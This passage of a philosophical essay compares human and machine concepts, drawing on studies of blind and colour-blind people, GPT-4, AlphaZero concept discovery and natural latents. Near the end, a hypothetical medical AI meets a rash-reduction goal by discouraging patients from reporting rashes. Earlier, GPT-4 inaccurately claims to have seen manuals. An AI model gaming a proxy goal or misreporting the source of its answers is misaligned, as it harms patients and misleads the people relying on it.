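Huh and colleagues could reply that stories and pictures of dragons are part of the world that produces their data, and that their mathematical argument doesn't require a fundamental level of reality. This seems a fair defence of the modest version. But the dragon example shows that two networks can give a word the same neighbours even when it has no referent, so this similarity doesn't establish that the word refers.

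Ramidi and Scharp prefer to explain the similarity through human experience. People encounter mountains and trails together, so they write about and photograph them together. The patterns in text and images are therefore similar, and networks trained on them learn similar arrangements. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that this causal history could also explain how a language model's words have meaning. The octopus in Bender and Koller's example could use a camera to build an arrangement of images, map it onto the islanders' words, and so learn what "coconut" stands for. But the right mapping is hard to find when the two arrangements agree only coarsely.

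They also discuss three reasons why the shared structure might be less universal than it appears.

**Shared algorithms.** Developers often train text and image networks with similar methods, which may make the networks' arrangements similar in form. Ramidi and Scharp compare this to compressing different files into the same ZIP format. Calibration with shuffled captions partly addresses this possibility. Shuffling doesn't change the overall form of either arrangement, so if the networks shared only that form, the shuffled pairs would score as well as the real ones. But the algorithms could still determine which patterns in the data the networks pick up.

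Vision networks learn from data shaped by human senses and interests, even when no person has labelled the pictures. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, and image compression discards details that people rarely notice. People also choose what to photograph and what to say about it.

All the data come from Earth, with its own gravity, atmosphere and forms of life. An intelligent creature from a very different environment might arrange things in a way that doesn't match ours at all.

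These explanations weaken the case that every capable mind must end up with the same concepts. They matter less for whether a patient and a chatbot have similar concepts of a rash, because both learned about rashes from people. Human-made data may explain why their concepts are arranged similarly, but that doesn't make the arrangements any less similar. If the similarity does come from human-made data, though, we can infer less about machines that learn from something else, such as a network trained only on chemical measurements of skin.

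Ramidi and Scharp suggest testing the alternatives in a simulated world whose underlying variables the researchers control. The researchers could generate images, sounds and text from the same events, then add noise to one medium or remove some of its data. They could then see whether separately trained networks still recovered the same structure. The simulation could also include sensors unlike any human sense and descriptions that no person had written, which a collection of captioned photographs cannot provide.

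## Blind people, colour-blind people and language models compared

People born blind live in the same world and speak the same languages as sighted people, but have one fewer sense. Comparing what the two groups know about colours, animals and acts of seeing shows how much of a concept people can acquire without sight. More recently, researchers have given language models some of the same tasks. These comparisons need a baseline, because people with all their senses also differ from one another.

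### How much people differ anyway

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 adults to complete nine sentences, such as "A plant is...", in 100 to 150 characters. The concepts were plant, flower and rose; clothing, jacket and blazer; and game, board game and chess. A network trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together turned each definition into a list of 768 numbers. For each concept, the researchers then compared everyone's definition with everyone else's:

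sharedness = (1 + average cosine similarity) / 2

Sharedness ranged from 0.79 for "plant" to 0.85 for "jacket". These figures look high partly because a cosine similarity of 0 gives a sharedness of 0.5. The average cosine similarity was about 0.57 between two people's definitions of a plant, and 0.60 between one person's definition of a rose and another's definition of a flower. By this measure, two people's definitions of the same thing can be less similar than their definitions of different things. "Plant" covers a lot, so people have more to choose from when they define it. Durstewitz and Buehler warn that equal distances between sentences may not mean equal differences between concepts.

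They found that 65 to 73 per cent of the variation in distances came from particular people being consistently far from everyone else, or consistently close. They take this as evidence that people have stable personal versions of a concept. But each person defined each concept only once, and a single oddly worded sentence will be far from all the others. Asking the same people again a month later would be a better test.

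Participants also chose which of two examples better matched their own understanding, such as an oak in a wild forest or an orchid in a pot. A person's own definition predicted the choice 63.0 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen stranger's definition predicted it 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The personal part of a definition therefore made little difference to which examples seemed typical.

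### Words for seeing

The English philosopher John Locke thought no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind man who had learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact and still think "yellow" describes how marigolds feel.

In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published a study of a blind four-year-old called Kelli. As Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kelli knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden and that milk was white. Landau and Gleitman found that young blind children understand that someone can look without seeing. When an adult told Kelli to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their faces. She seems to have understood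 looking as exploring with the main sense one uses to examine things.

Adults who have been blind from birth also know a lot about verbs for seeing. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) found that blind and sighted adults judge the same verbs to be similar in meaning. Both groups distinguish staring, which is intense and prolonged, from peeking, which is brief. They also distinguish flashing from glowing. Other senses may help, since sounds and touches can also be brief or prolonged. Colour is a harder test because hearing and touch have nothing like it.

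### Facts about appearance, and inferences from kind

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. The participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers correlated each person's groupings with the average for a group. When they compared a sighted person with the sighted group, they left that person out of the average.

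| Sorted by | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The first column is the baseline. Blind people agreed with the sighted group about shape nearly as much as sighted people did, and the difference could be due to chance, but they hardly agreed with the group about colour.

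Kim, Elli and Bedny conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers. Colour is hard to infer in this way, since polar bears, sheep and swans are all white. If blind people instead learned what animals look like from sighted people's descriptions, they should do best on colour, which is the easiest to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their labels for shapes were long and varied.

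The blind participants' answers support this explanation. Half of them wrongly said that hippos have fur, which is a sensible guess about a mammal. More than half said that sharks have scales, which most sighted participants denied. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. In another task, participants heard or read the names of three animals and chose the one whose shape differed most from the others. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

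The evidence doesn't rule out learning from descriptions, because people may rarely mention animals' colours, even if they are easy to describe. But other work also suggests that blind people's inferences about colour are better than their knowledge of particular colours. In one study, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. Yet Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021) that the two groups reason about colour in much the same way. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also judged that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars.

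*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many people born blind know that red is more similar to orange than to green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but to a lesser extent.

People can know the colours of objects without colour affecting which objects seem similar to them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. A quiz about colours would not have shown that they sorted without using colour.

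Some of these differences may come from expertise, not sight. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2025) reports that blind and sighted people's similarity judgments differed more for birds and mammals than for places. Sighted people in industrialised societies tend to compare animals by how they look, while experts rely more on behaviour and ecology. Blind and sighted ornithologists might therefore agree more than blind and sighted amateurs do, but nobody seems to have tested this.

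### How many colours does a storybook have?

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and a language model how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but be useless or distracting in the other.

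The participants were 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people, 40 of whom served as a reference group. The model was a text-only version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The first column below gives the average correlation between one person's answers and those of the reference group or GPT-4. The second uses each group's average answers to compare how much the two objects in each pair differed.

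| Comparison | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted with sighted | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind with sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

All three assigned more colours to objects for which colours are useful. Another group of people had rated how useful colours would be for each object, and these ratings predicted the blind participants' answers (0.82) about as well as the sighted participants' (0.84). This is good evidence that people can infer how colourful something is from what it is for.

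It is harder to tell how GPT-4 reached its answers. When asked about fairy-tale books, one sighted person mentioned the ones at home, and a blind person said that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", but it had never seen a manual, so this can't be an accurate report of where the answer came from. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about an object's purpose or relies on its much larger store of text. Its answers about some objects were very different from people's. For example, it gave tape for scrapbooking far more colours, relative to its other answers, than either human group did.

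### Matching colours by their similarities

Colour-blind people can see but confuse colours that others tell apart. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used ratings of how different 93 colours look from one another, given by 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. They also asked GPT-3.5 and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 to rate the same colours from their HEX codes, the six-character codes that web designers use.

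Calculating an ordinary correlation requires assuming that one group's red corresponds to the other's red. Kawakita and colleagues tried to find the correspondence from the ratings alone. Other researchers have matched words with pictures in a similar way, but this program could divide a colour among several possible partners. It ran 500 searches and kept the result with the least mismatch between the two sets of ratings. The team then checked how many of the 93 colours it had matched with the same colour in the other group.

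| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5 |
| Red-green colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7 |

Guessing would match about one colour. RGB and LAB are standard numerical coordinate systems for colours, and engineers designed LAB so that the distance between two colours would roughly reflect how different they look. LAB's correlation with human ratings is nearly as high as GPT-4's, but the program could match almost none of its colours. A high correlation is therefore possible even when individual colours are poorly matched, as it was when every cat and car was wrongly paired. The poor RGB result also suggests that GPT-4 wasn't simply comparing the numbers in the codes.

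GPT-4's colour ratings matched those of people with typical vision much more closely than colour-blind people's ratings did. It had presumably learned from a lot of writing about colour by people with typical vision. Its colour categories also depend on the language of the question. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues found that it sorted the same HEX codes differently in Russian and English (*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, 2024).

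*Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people connect colours with emotions in very similar ways to other people, even though they see the colours differently. This was true whether they saw patches of colour or only the words, so these associations probably don't depend on how the colours look to someone now.

### What this says about an inverted spectrum

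In an old philosophical puzzle, two people agree that tomatoes are red and grass is green, but a tomato gives one of them the experience that grass gives the other. Both learned colour words from the same objects, so they never discover the difference by talking.

An inversion like this could escape notice only if it preserved the similarities between colours. If colours formed an even wheel, flipping it over would keep the distances between them the same. Kawakita and colleagues' results suggest that human colour similarities are less symmetrical than that, because otherwise the program would have had several equally good ways to match the 93 colours. Someone whose colour experiences were a reshuffled version of other people's should therefore rate the similarity of some pairs differently.

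The study used group averages, however, which would hide one unusual person among hundreds. The method also can't detect someone whose experiences are completely different from other people's but related to one another in the same way, just as points representing kitchen utensils can have the same distances between them as points representing animals.

Another problem is that the ratings may not come from experience. People born blind know that red is close to orange, and GPT-4 rated colours from codes. If matching 85 colours were enough to show that two parties have the same experience of red, it would show that GPT-4 has it too, which few people would accept on the basis of similarity ratings.

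### Ordinary objects

Du and colleagues, whose study Ramidi and Scharp describe, extended the comparison to everyday things. They analysed 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects in all. The judgements came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images.

There are more than a billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so the answers covered only a small fraction of them. To fill the gaps, the researchers gave each object a position on 66 dimensions, so that the positions accounted for a group's answers. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as being related to animals or having a fine pattern. The models' arrangements of the objects were similar to the human one and to patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

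If two parties pick the same odd one out, that doesn't show that they agree about what the objects look like. Kim, Elli and Bedny's blind participants chose the giraffe because of the kind of animal it is, even when the question was about shape. Answering by kind is even easier when the question doesn't say how to compare the objects.

In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated separate features of words. The models agreed with people best on features that don't involve the senses, less well on sensory features, and worst on features related to movement. These results are consistent with GPT-4's success with colours, because colour similarity is only one sensory feature, and designers and scientists have described it in unusual detail.

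The models in all these studies date from around 2023, and developers have replaced them several times since. In the colour study, GPT-3.5 matched 11 colours and GPT-4 matched 85, so these results are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would score.

### Reference, cognitive significance and conception

The blind participants who didn't call bananas yellow were wrong about bananas, so their word "yellow" must already have referred to yellow. Their deference to sighted speakers can explain why it did. Colour-blind people's "red" presumably refers to red too, although the program matched only 7 of their colours with everyone else's. Thinkers can therefore refer to the same colours without arranging them in the same way. GPT-4's 85 matches don't settle what its colour words refer to either, because its answers were about particular colours only through codes that people had already assigned to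 those colours.

None of these experiments tested cognitive significance directly, but a thought experiment can help. Suppose surgeons give sight to a woman born blind, then show her a red card without naming its colour. She could admire the colour and wonder whether it was red. "That's red" would then be news to her, so by Frege's test she would have two concepts of one colour, the one she had used for years and a new visual one. Most sighted adults recognise red too easily to be in her position.

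In conversation, however, her old concept would have worked much as a sighted person's does. If a friend had told her they'd bought a red car, she could have inferred that it wasn't green without an extra premise about which colour the friend meant.

Conceptions differ the most, and blind people and language models tend to have different gaps. Many blind people can explain why a kind of object would have a particular colour without knowing which colour it has. Text-only GPT-4 knows the colours of a great many things, and Hauptman and colleagues mention that it gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. It is less clear whether it understands why things have those colours. Some smaller models get even familiar colours wrong, and say that bananas are green, because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual.

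## When one system's concepts can be translated into another's

Sighted people can teach a blind friend a lot about colour because she already understands nearly everything else they say about cars and bananas. Teaching a concept would be harder if the teacher and learner had less in common. Some philosophers and scientists have suggested that two ways of thinking could have so little in common that nobody could translate one into the other.

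### Davidson on conceptual schemes

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that Hopi and English organise experience too differently to be "calibrated". The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists from different traditions "live in different worlds". Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, points out that Whorf used English to explain Hopi sentences, and that Kuhn explained outdated science very well in modern terms.

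Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language we couldn't translate at all, and we would need some other reason to call it a language. One possible reason is that it organises the world, but organising requires several things to organise. Someone can arrange the shirts in a closet but not the closet itself, and a language that sorted familiar things would be at least partly translatable.

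We might instead say that the alien scheme fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He thinks we have no notion of truth in a language apart from translation. For example, we say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of that sentence.

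This is the weakest step when the other party is a machine. On a functional theory, a network's state can be accurate or inaccurate even if nobody yet has a word for what it represents.

Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally. One language may have a single word for a group of things that no single word in another language covers. We can describe such a gap because the two languages pick out the same individual things and most of the translation succeeds. But he denies that these gaps show a difference in conceptual schemes. If a friend looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, the friend may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, or may use "yawl" differently. Davidson thinks that no general principle forces us to attribute such a difference to people's concepts rather than their beliefs.

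The philosopher Howard Sankey objects that Davidson's argument applies only to theories that can't be translated into the language of the person discussing them. Someone could use a third language to argue that two sets of theoretical terms don't translate into each other. A person and a machine are more likely to have this sort of local mismatch than to have nothing in common.

### Languages with a different structure

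Eklund thought there could be languages with predicates like "grue". In his book *Alien Structure*, he defends the more radical possibility that some languages could be of a different kind from any we know. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, he says he thinks that knowing how every human language works would obviously not tell us how language works in general. According to Mahant (2025), a review also titled *Alien Structure*, the book's main argument is that it would be a miracle if the languages familiar to us included every possible kind.

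Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of semantic resources, such as new categories of expression or new ways of combining them. New vocabulary doesn't make a language alien in this sense, and neither does unusual grammar. For example, a language might have only one type of word and form sentences by putting words side by side. If "αβγ" means that three things stand in a certain relation, English can say the same thing with a noun and a verb. In an alien language, words might be connected to the world by some relation other than reference.

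Mahant thinks such a language would be difficult to recognise. If very different sentences can have familiar contents, familiar sentences might have alien contents, and we would need a theory connecting sentences to contents to tell. So a chatbot's fluent English is not conclusive evidence that its sentences have contents like ours. But Eklund's argument gives no particular reason to think they differ, since it is about which languages are possible, not which ones machines use.

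### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

A new concept is easier to investigate in a familiar domain, and chess is the best-studied machine example. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could use probes to recover many human chess concepts from its network. AlphaZero also seems to have developed concepts that people lack.

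In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts and teach them to people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that a direction in AlphaZero's activation space can represent one. Other researchers have found many human concepts represented this way, but the method would miss any concept the network stores in a more complicated form.

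AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred from a given position with a line that the search had rated lower. They discarded pairs with similar ratings, because AlphaZero's choice might have been arbitrary. For each remaining pair, they looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher.

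Suppose a layer has three units, and one position in the preferred line produces the activations (5, 2, 1), while the corresponding position in the inferior line produces (3, 2, 4). To score a position, we multiply each activation by the matching entry of a candidate vector and add the results. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred position 5 and the inferior one 3, so it passes. The vector (0, 0, 1) gives them 1 and 4, so it fails. The real vector had to pass at each step of the line, and against several inferior lines that branched off at different points. Among the vectors that passed, the program chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave out irrelevant units. If AlphaZero seemed to have chosen a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the test.

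They then filtered the results in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They gave another AI agent, which lacked the concept, example positions for it. They kept the concept only if these examples helped the agent improve faster on positions of that kind. Examples chosen with a random vector should produce no such improvement.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if its vector contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games.

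To decide which layers to search, the researchers had compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games, feeding both into AlphaZero's network. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions, although the input positions varied in fewer. This is reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's games contain patterns missing from human games, but weaker evidence that no person has the concepts, since a grandmaster might understand an idea and still avoid playing it.

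One of the resulting concepts involves manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. In one position, White appears to be attacking the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead brings its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues warn that such a concept is hard to label without oversimplifying it.

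Finally, Schut and colleagues tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and then took another test. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. The researchers call this a preliminary study.

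The study had only four players, and an earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes no control group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice, or from learning what sort of move the experimenters wanted.

### A concept or a skill with the same effects

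Even if the teaching worked, the grandmasters might have learned only to choose similar moves, without acquiring AlphaZero's concept. For example, they might have learned to look harder for quiet moves whenever an attack seemed obvious. That rule would lead them to the queen's retreat even if they didn't understand why the retreat works.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by teaching players one concept and testing them on another. A general habit of looking for quiet moves should help with both, while knowledge of a particular concept should help mainly in positions where it applies. Researchers could also ask players to use the concept in new ways, such as recognising when an opponent is about to carry out the same plan or explaining why a small change to the position would make the plan fail. A player who could do all this would have learned something they can reuse in their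 thinking, not just a better instinct for certain moves.

Whether the grandmaster's concept is the *same* as AlphaZero's depends on one's theory of concepts. On an inferential-role view it probably isn't, since the grandmaster connects the idea to remembered games and general principles, and AlphaZero connects it to the results of an enormous search. On a binding view, the teaching would help connect the player's concept to the machine's, though one would first have to extend the view to AlphaZero's internal states. It is easier to argue on functional grounds that the two concepts refer to the same thing, as long as the same feature of positions explains why both parties' plans succeed.

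The concepts also may not be new. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. The researchers suspect that people become attached to using certain ideas in certain positions, whereas AlphaZero is more flexible. If a concept is a combination of familiar ideas, a patient coach might convey it with a long description in existing chess vocabulary. Davidson could also say that AlphaZero and the players differed mostly in their beliefs about when to regroup.

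### New words for a machine's concepts

A concept that takes a page to describe is awkward to use in conversation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such concepts, as English speakers did with "doomscroll". People would use some of these words to name machines' concepts and others to give machines precise versions of human concepts.

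New words might also prevent the common mistake of assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment, but its responses may differ from human judgments in ways nobody has noticed. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version its own name, as a reminder to look for those differences.

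They consider the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway, and reply that machines with superhuman abilities are likely to move further from them. They also consider the objection that existing words are enough. They reply that a long description may be possible but is hard to combine with other words. For example, someone who had no word for "house" and had to describe one every time could hardly invent "houseboat".

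As a proof of concept, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example paired a preferred answer with a rejected one, both responding to a request containing the word. Because no other parameter changed, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

They tried this three times with Gemma, an open model from Google:

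1. A word for keeping to a requested length. When they asked in ordinary English for answers of several hundred words, Gemma never met the requested length on the test questions. With the new word it did so much more often.
2. A word for giving varied answers. They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find a given number within ten attempts 69 per cent of the time. Gemma so often guessed 5 or 7 that it had only about a 20 per cent chance after 100 attempts. The new word greatly increased that chance.
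3. A word for Gemma's own standard of a good answer. They trained it on answers that Gemma itself had scored high or low. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good.

Only the last test concerns a machine's concept that people might want to learn. The difference in scores is fairly small, but the word worked when combined with "not", although the training had not included its negation. The researchers also learned from the answers that refusals were often among those Gemma scored lowest. When asked for a recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused to give one.

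The tests show more about control than understanding. A word may reliably produce long answers without the model having acquired the human concept of length, and people can use a word for Gemma's standard before they know what that standard is. Hewitt and colleagues say that one can refer to a concept without understanding it. Using a word this way is much like Putnam's use of "elm", except that people would be deferring to a machine. The qua problem also arises again, because someone who coins a word by pointing to a set of highly scored answers might be naming their quality by Gemma's standard, their enthusiastic tone or their length.

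### Natural latents

Coining a word doesn't guarantee that both parties have a concept for it to express. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell look for mathematical conditions under which one agent can be sure that another's model contains an equivalent of its own concept.

Two hypothetical agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same data. Each model contains a latent variable, which the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor uses a disease to explain symptoms. Alice and Bob make the same predictions but may use different latent variables. Alice wants to know when she can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

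Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the data and Λ a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions.

**Mediation.** The two parts are independent once we know Λ, so Λ accounts for everything that one part could tell us about the other:

P(X₁ and X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

**Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

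A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an approximate example. We can estimate it from any sizeable region of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by measuring those in a distant region.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

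We can see why a natural latent is enough by fixing the value of Bob's variable. The two parts of the data are then independent. Alice can calculate her variable from either part, and the two calculations always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so her variable has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

To see why nothing less is enough, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his variable. This satisfies mediation because once he knows X₁, he can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so she must be able to work out her variable from X₁ alone. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so she must be able to work it out from X₂ alone too.

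### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose Alice and Bob watch 2,000 flips of a coin and divide them into two halves of 1,000. Alice's variable is the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. If she doesn't know the bias, 700 heads in the first half are a good reason to expect about 700 in the second. Once she knows it, the first half gives her no more information about the second, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

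Redundancy holds only approximately. For a nearly even coin, the standard error of an estimate from 1,000 flips is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

If the first half contains 512 heads and the second contains 495, the two estimates are 0.512 and 0.495, which are close but not equal.

The table shows some variables that Bob might use instead, and whether Alice could work out the bias from each.

| Bob's variable | Does it make the halves independent? | Can he recover it from each half? | Does it give Alice the bias? |
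|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of heads | Yes | Approximately | Yes |
| The bias and the year on the coin | Yes | Only the bias, approximately | Yes |
| Every flip in the first half | Yes | Not from the second half | To within about 0.016 |
| Whether heads or tails was commoner in the first half | No | Nearly always | No |

If Bob puts the odds of heads at 1.5 to 1, Alice can divide 1.5 by 2.5 to get the coin's bias, 0.6. Her concept can still be translated even if Bob also knows things she doesn't, such as the year on the coin. But she can't work out the bias from a variable that records only whether heads are in the majority, because that is compatible with a bias of either 0.6 or 0.9.

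The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, every bias is equally likely beforehand, and someone uses the second thousand flips of a coin to infer which side came up more often in the first thousand. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain, because the answer is in serious doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of even. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first thousand.

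Approximation still can't remove every difficulty. Alice can't learn the bias to every decimal place from a finite number of flips. If she rounds it to the nearest tenth, she will usually get the same answer from both halves, but the rounded figure no longer accounts for everything they share. Among coins rounded to 0.6, one with a bias of 0.64 will tend to produce more heads in both halves than one with a bias of 0.56. Coarser rounding makes redundancy easier to satisfy and mediation harder.

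### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that both agents predict the same data. They may disagree about other observations, but they must give the same probabilities to the ones they are comparing. Grandmasters and AlphaZero don't meet this condition in the positions that matter most, because AlphaZero is better at predicting how a game will go. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the concepts people would most like to learn from AlphaZero. A dermatologist and a text-only chatbot share even less data, since the chatbot receives only text and can't see a patient's leg.

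The agents must also divide the data into the same parts, and Bob's variable must account for everything those parts have in common. A trained network might not have such a variable. Not every set of data has a natural latent, either. An exact one exists only if the parts become independent once we know some quantity that can be determined with certainty from any one of them.

"Rash" only partly fits the definition. Suppose a clinic takes two photographs of the same leg. They share its skin tone, its shape and an old scar, so knowing only that the leg has a rash doesn't make the photographs independent. But if each photograph alone reveals the rash, "rash" satisfies redundancy, and half of the theorem applies. Any variable that accounts for everything the photographs share must determine whether there is a rash. A machine with such a variable would have the information needed to apply the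 dermatologist's word, even if it had no separate state for rashes.

The theorem establishes that a function exists, but the function could be extremely complicated, which would make the information hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to discover which words go with which variables. The theorem also doesn't determine what a variable refers to, so Quine's two translators could have equivalent variables and still disagree about what "gavagai" refers to.

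### Goals stated in human concepts

Translation matters in practice to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Suppose developers want a medical system to reduce rashes. They can give it that goal only if something in its model of the world corresponds to rashes. If the closest match is patients' *reports* of rashes, the system could meet its goal by discouraging patients from reporting them.

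A related problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is how to draw out a system's knowledge when people can't check its answers. The forum post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects the chess research to this problem and mentions Collin Burns's argument that finding concepts without human labels should still work when a system's abilities exceed ours.

A goal that begins with the right target could lose it if the system later replaces its model with a better one. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a similar problem in science, where general relativity had to agree with Newton's theory of gravity wherever that theory worked. If a concept is a natural latent, any new model that meets Wentworth and Lorell's assumptions will still determine the concept's value. But this protects the goal only where the old model's predictions were right, and systems usually replace a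 model because some of its predictions were wrong.
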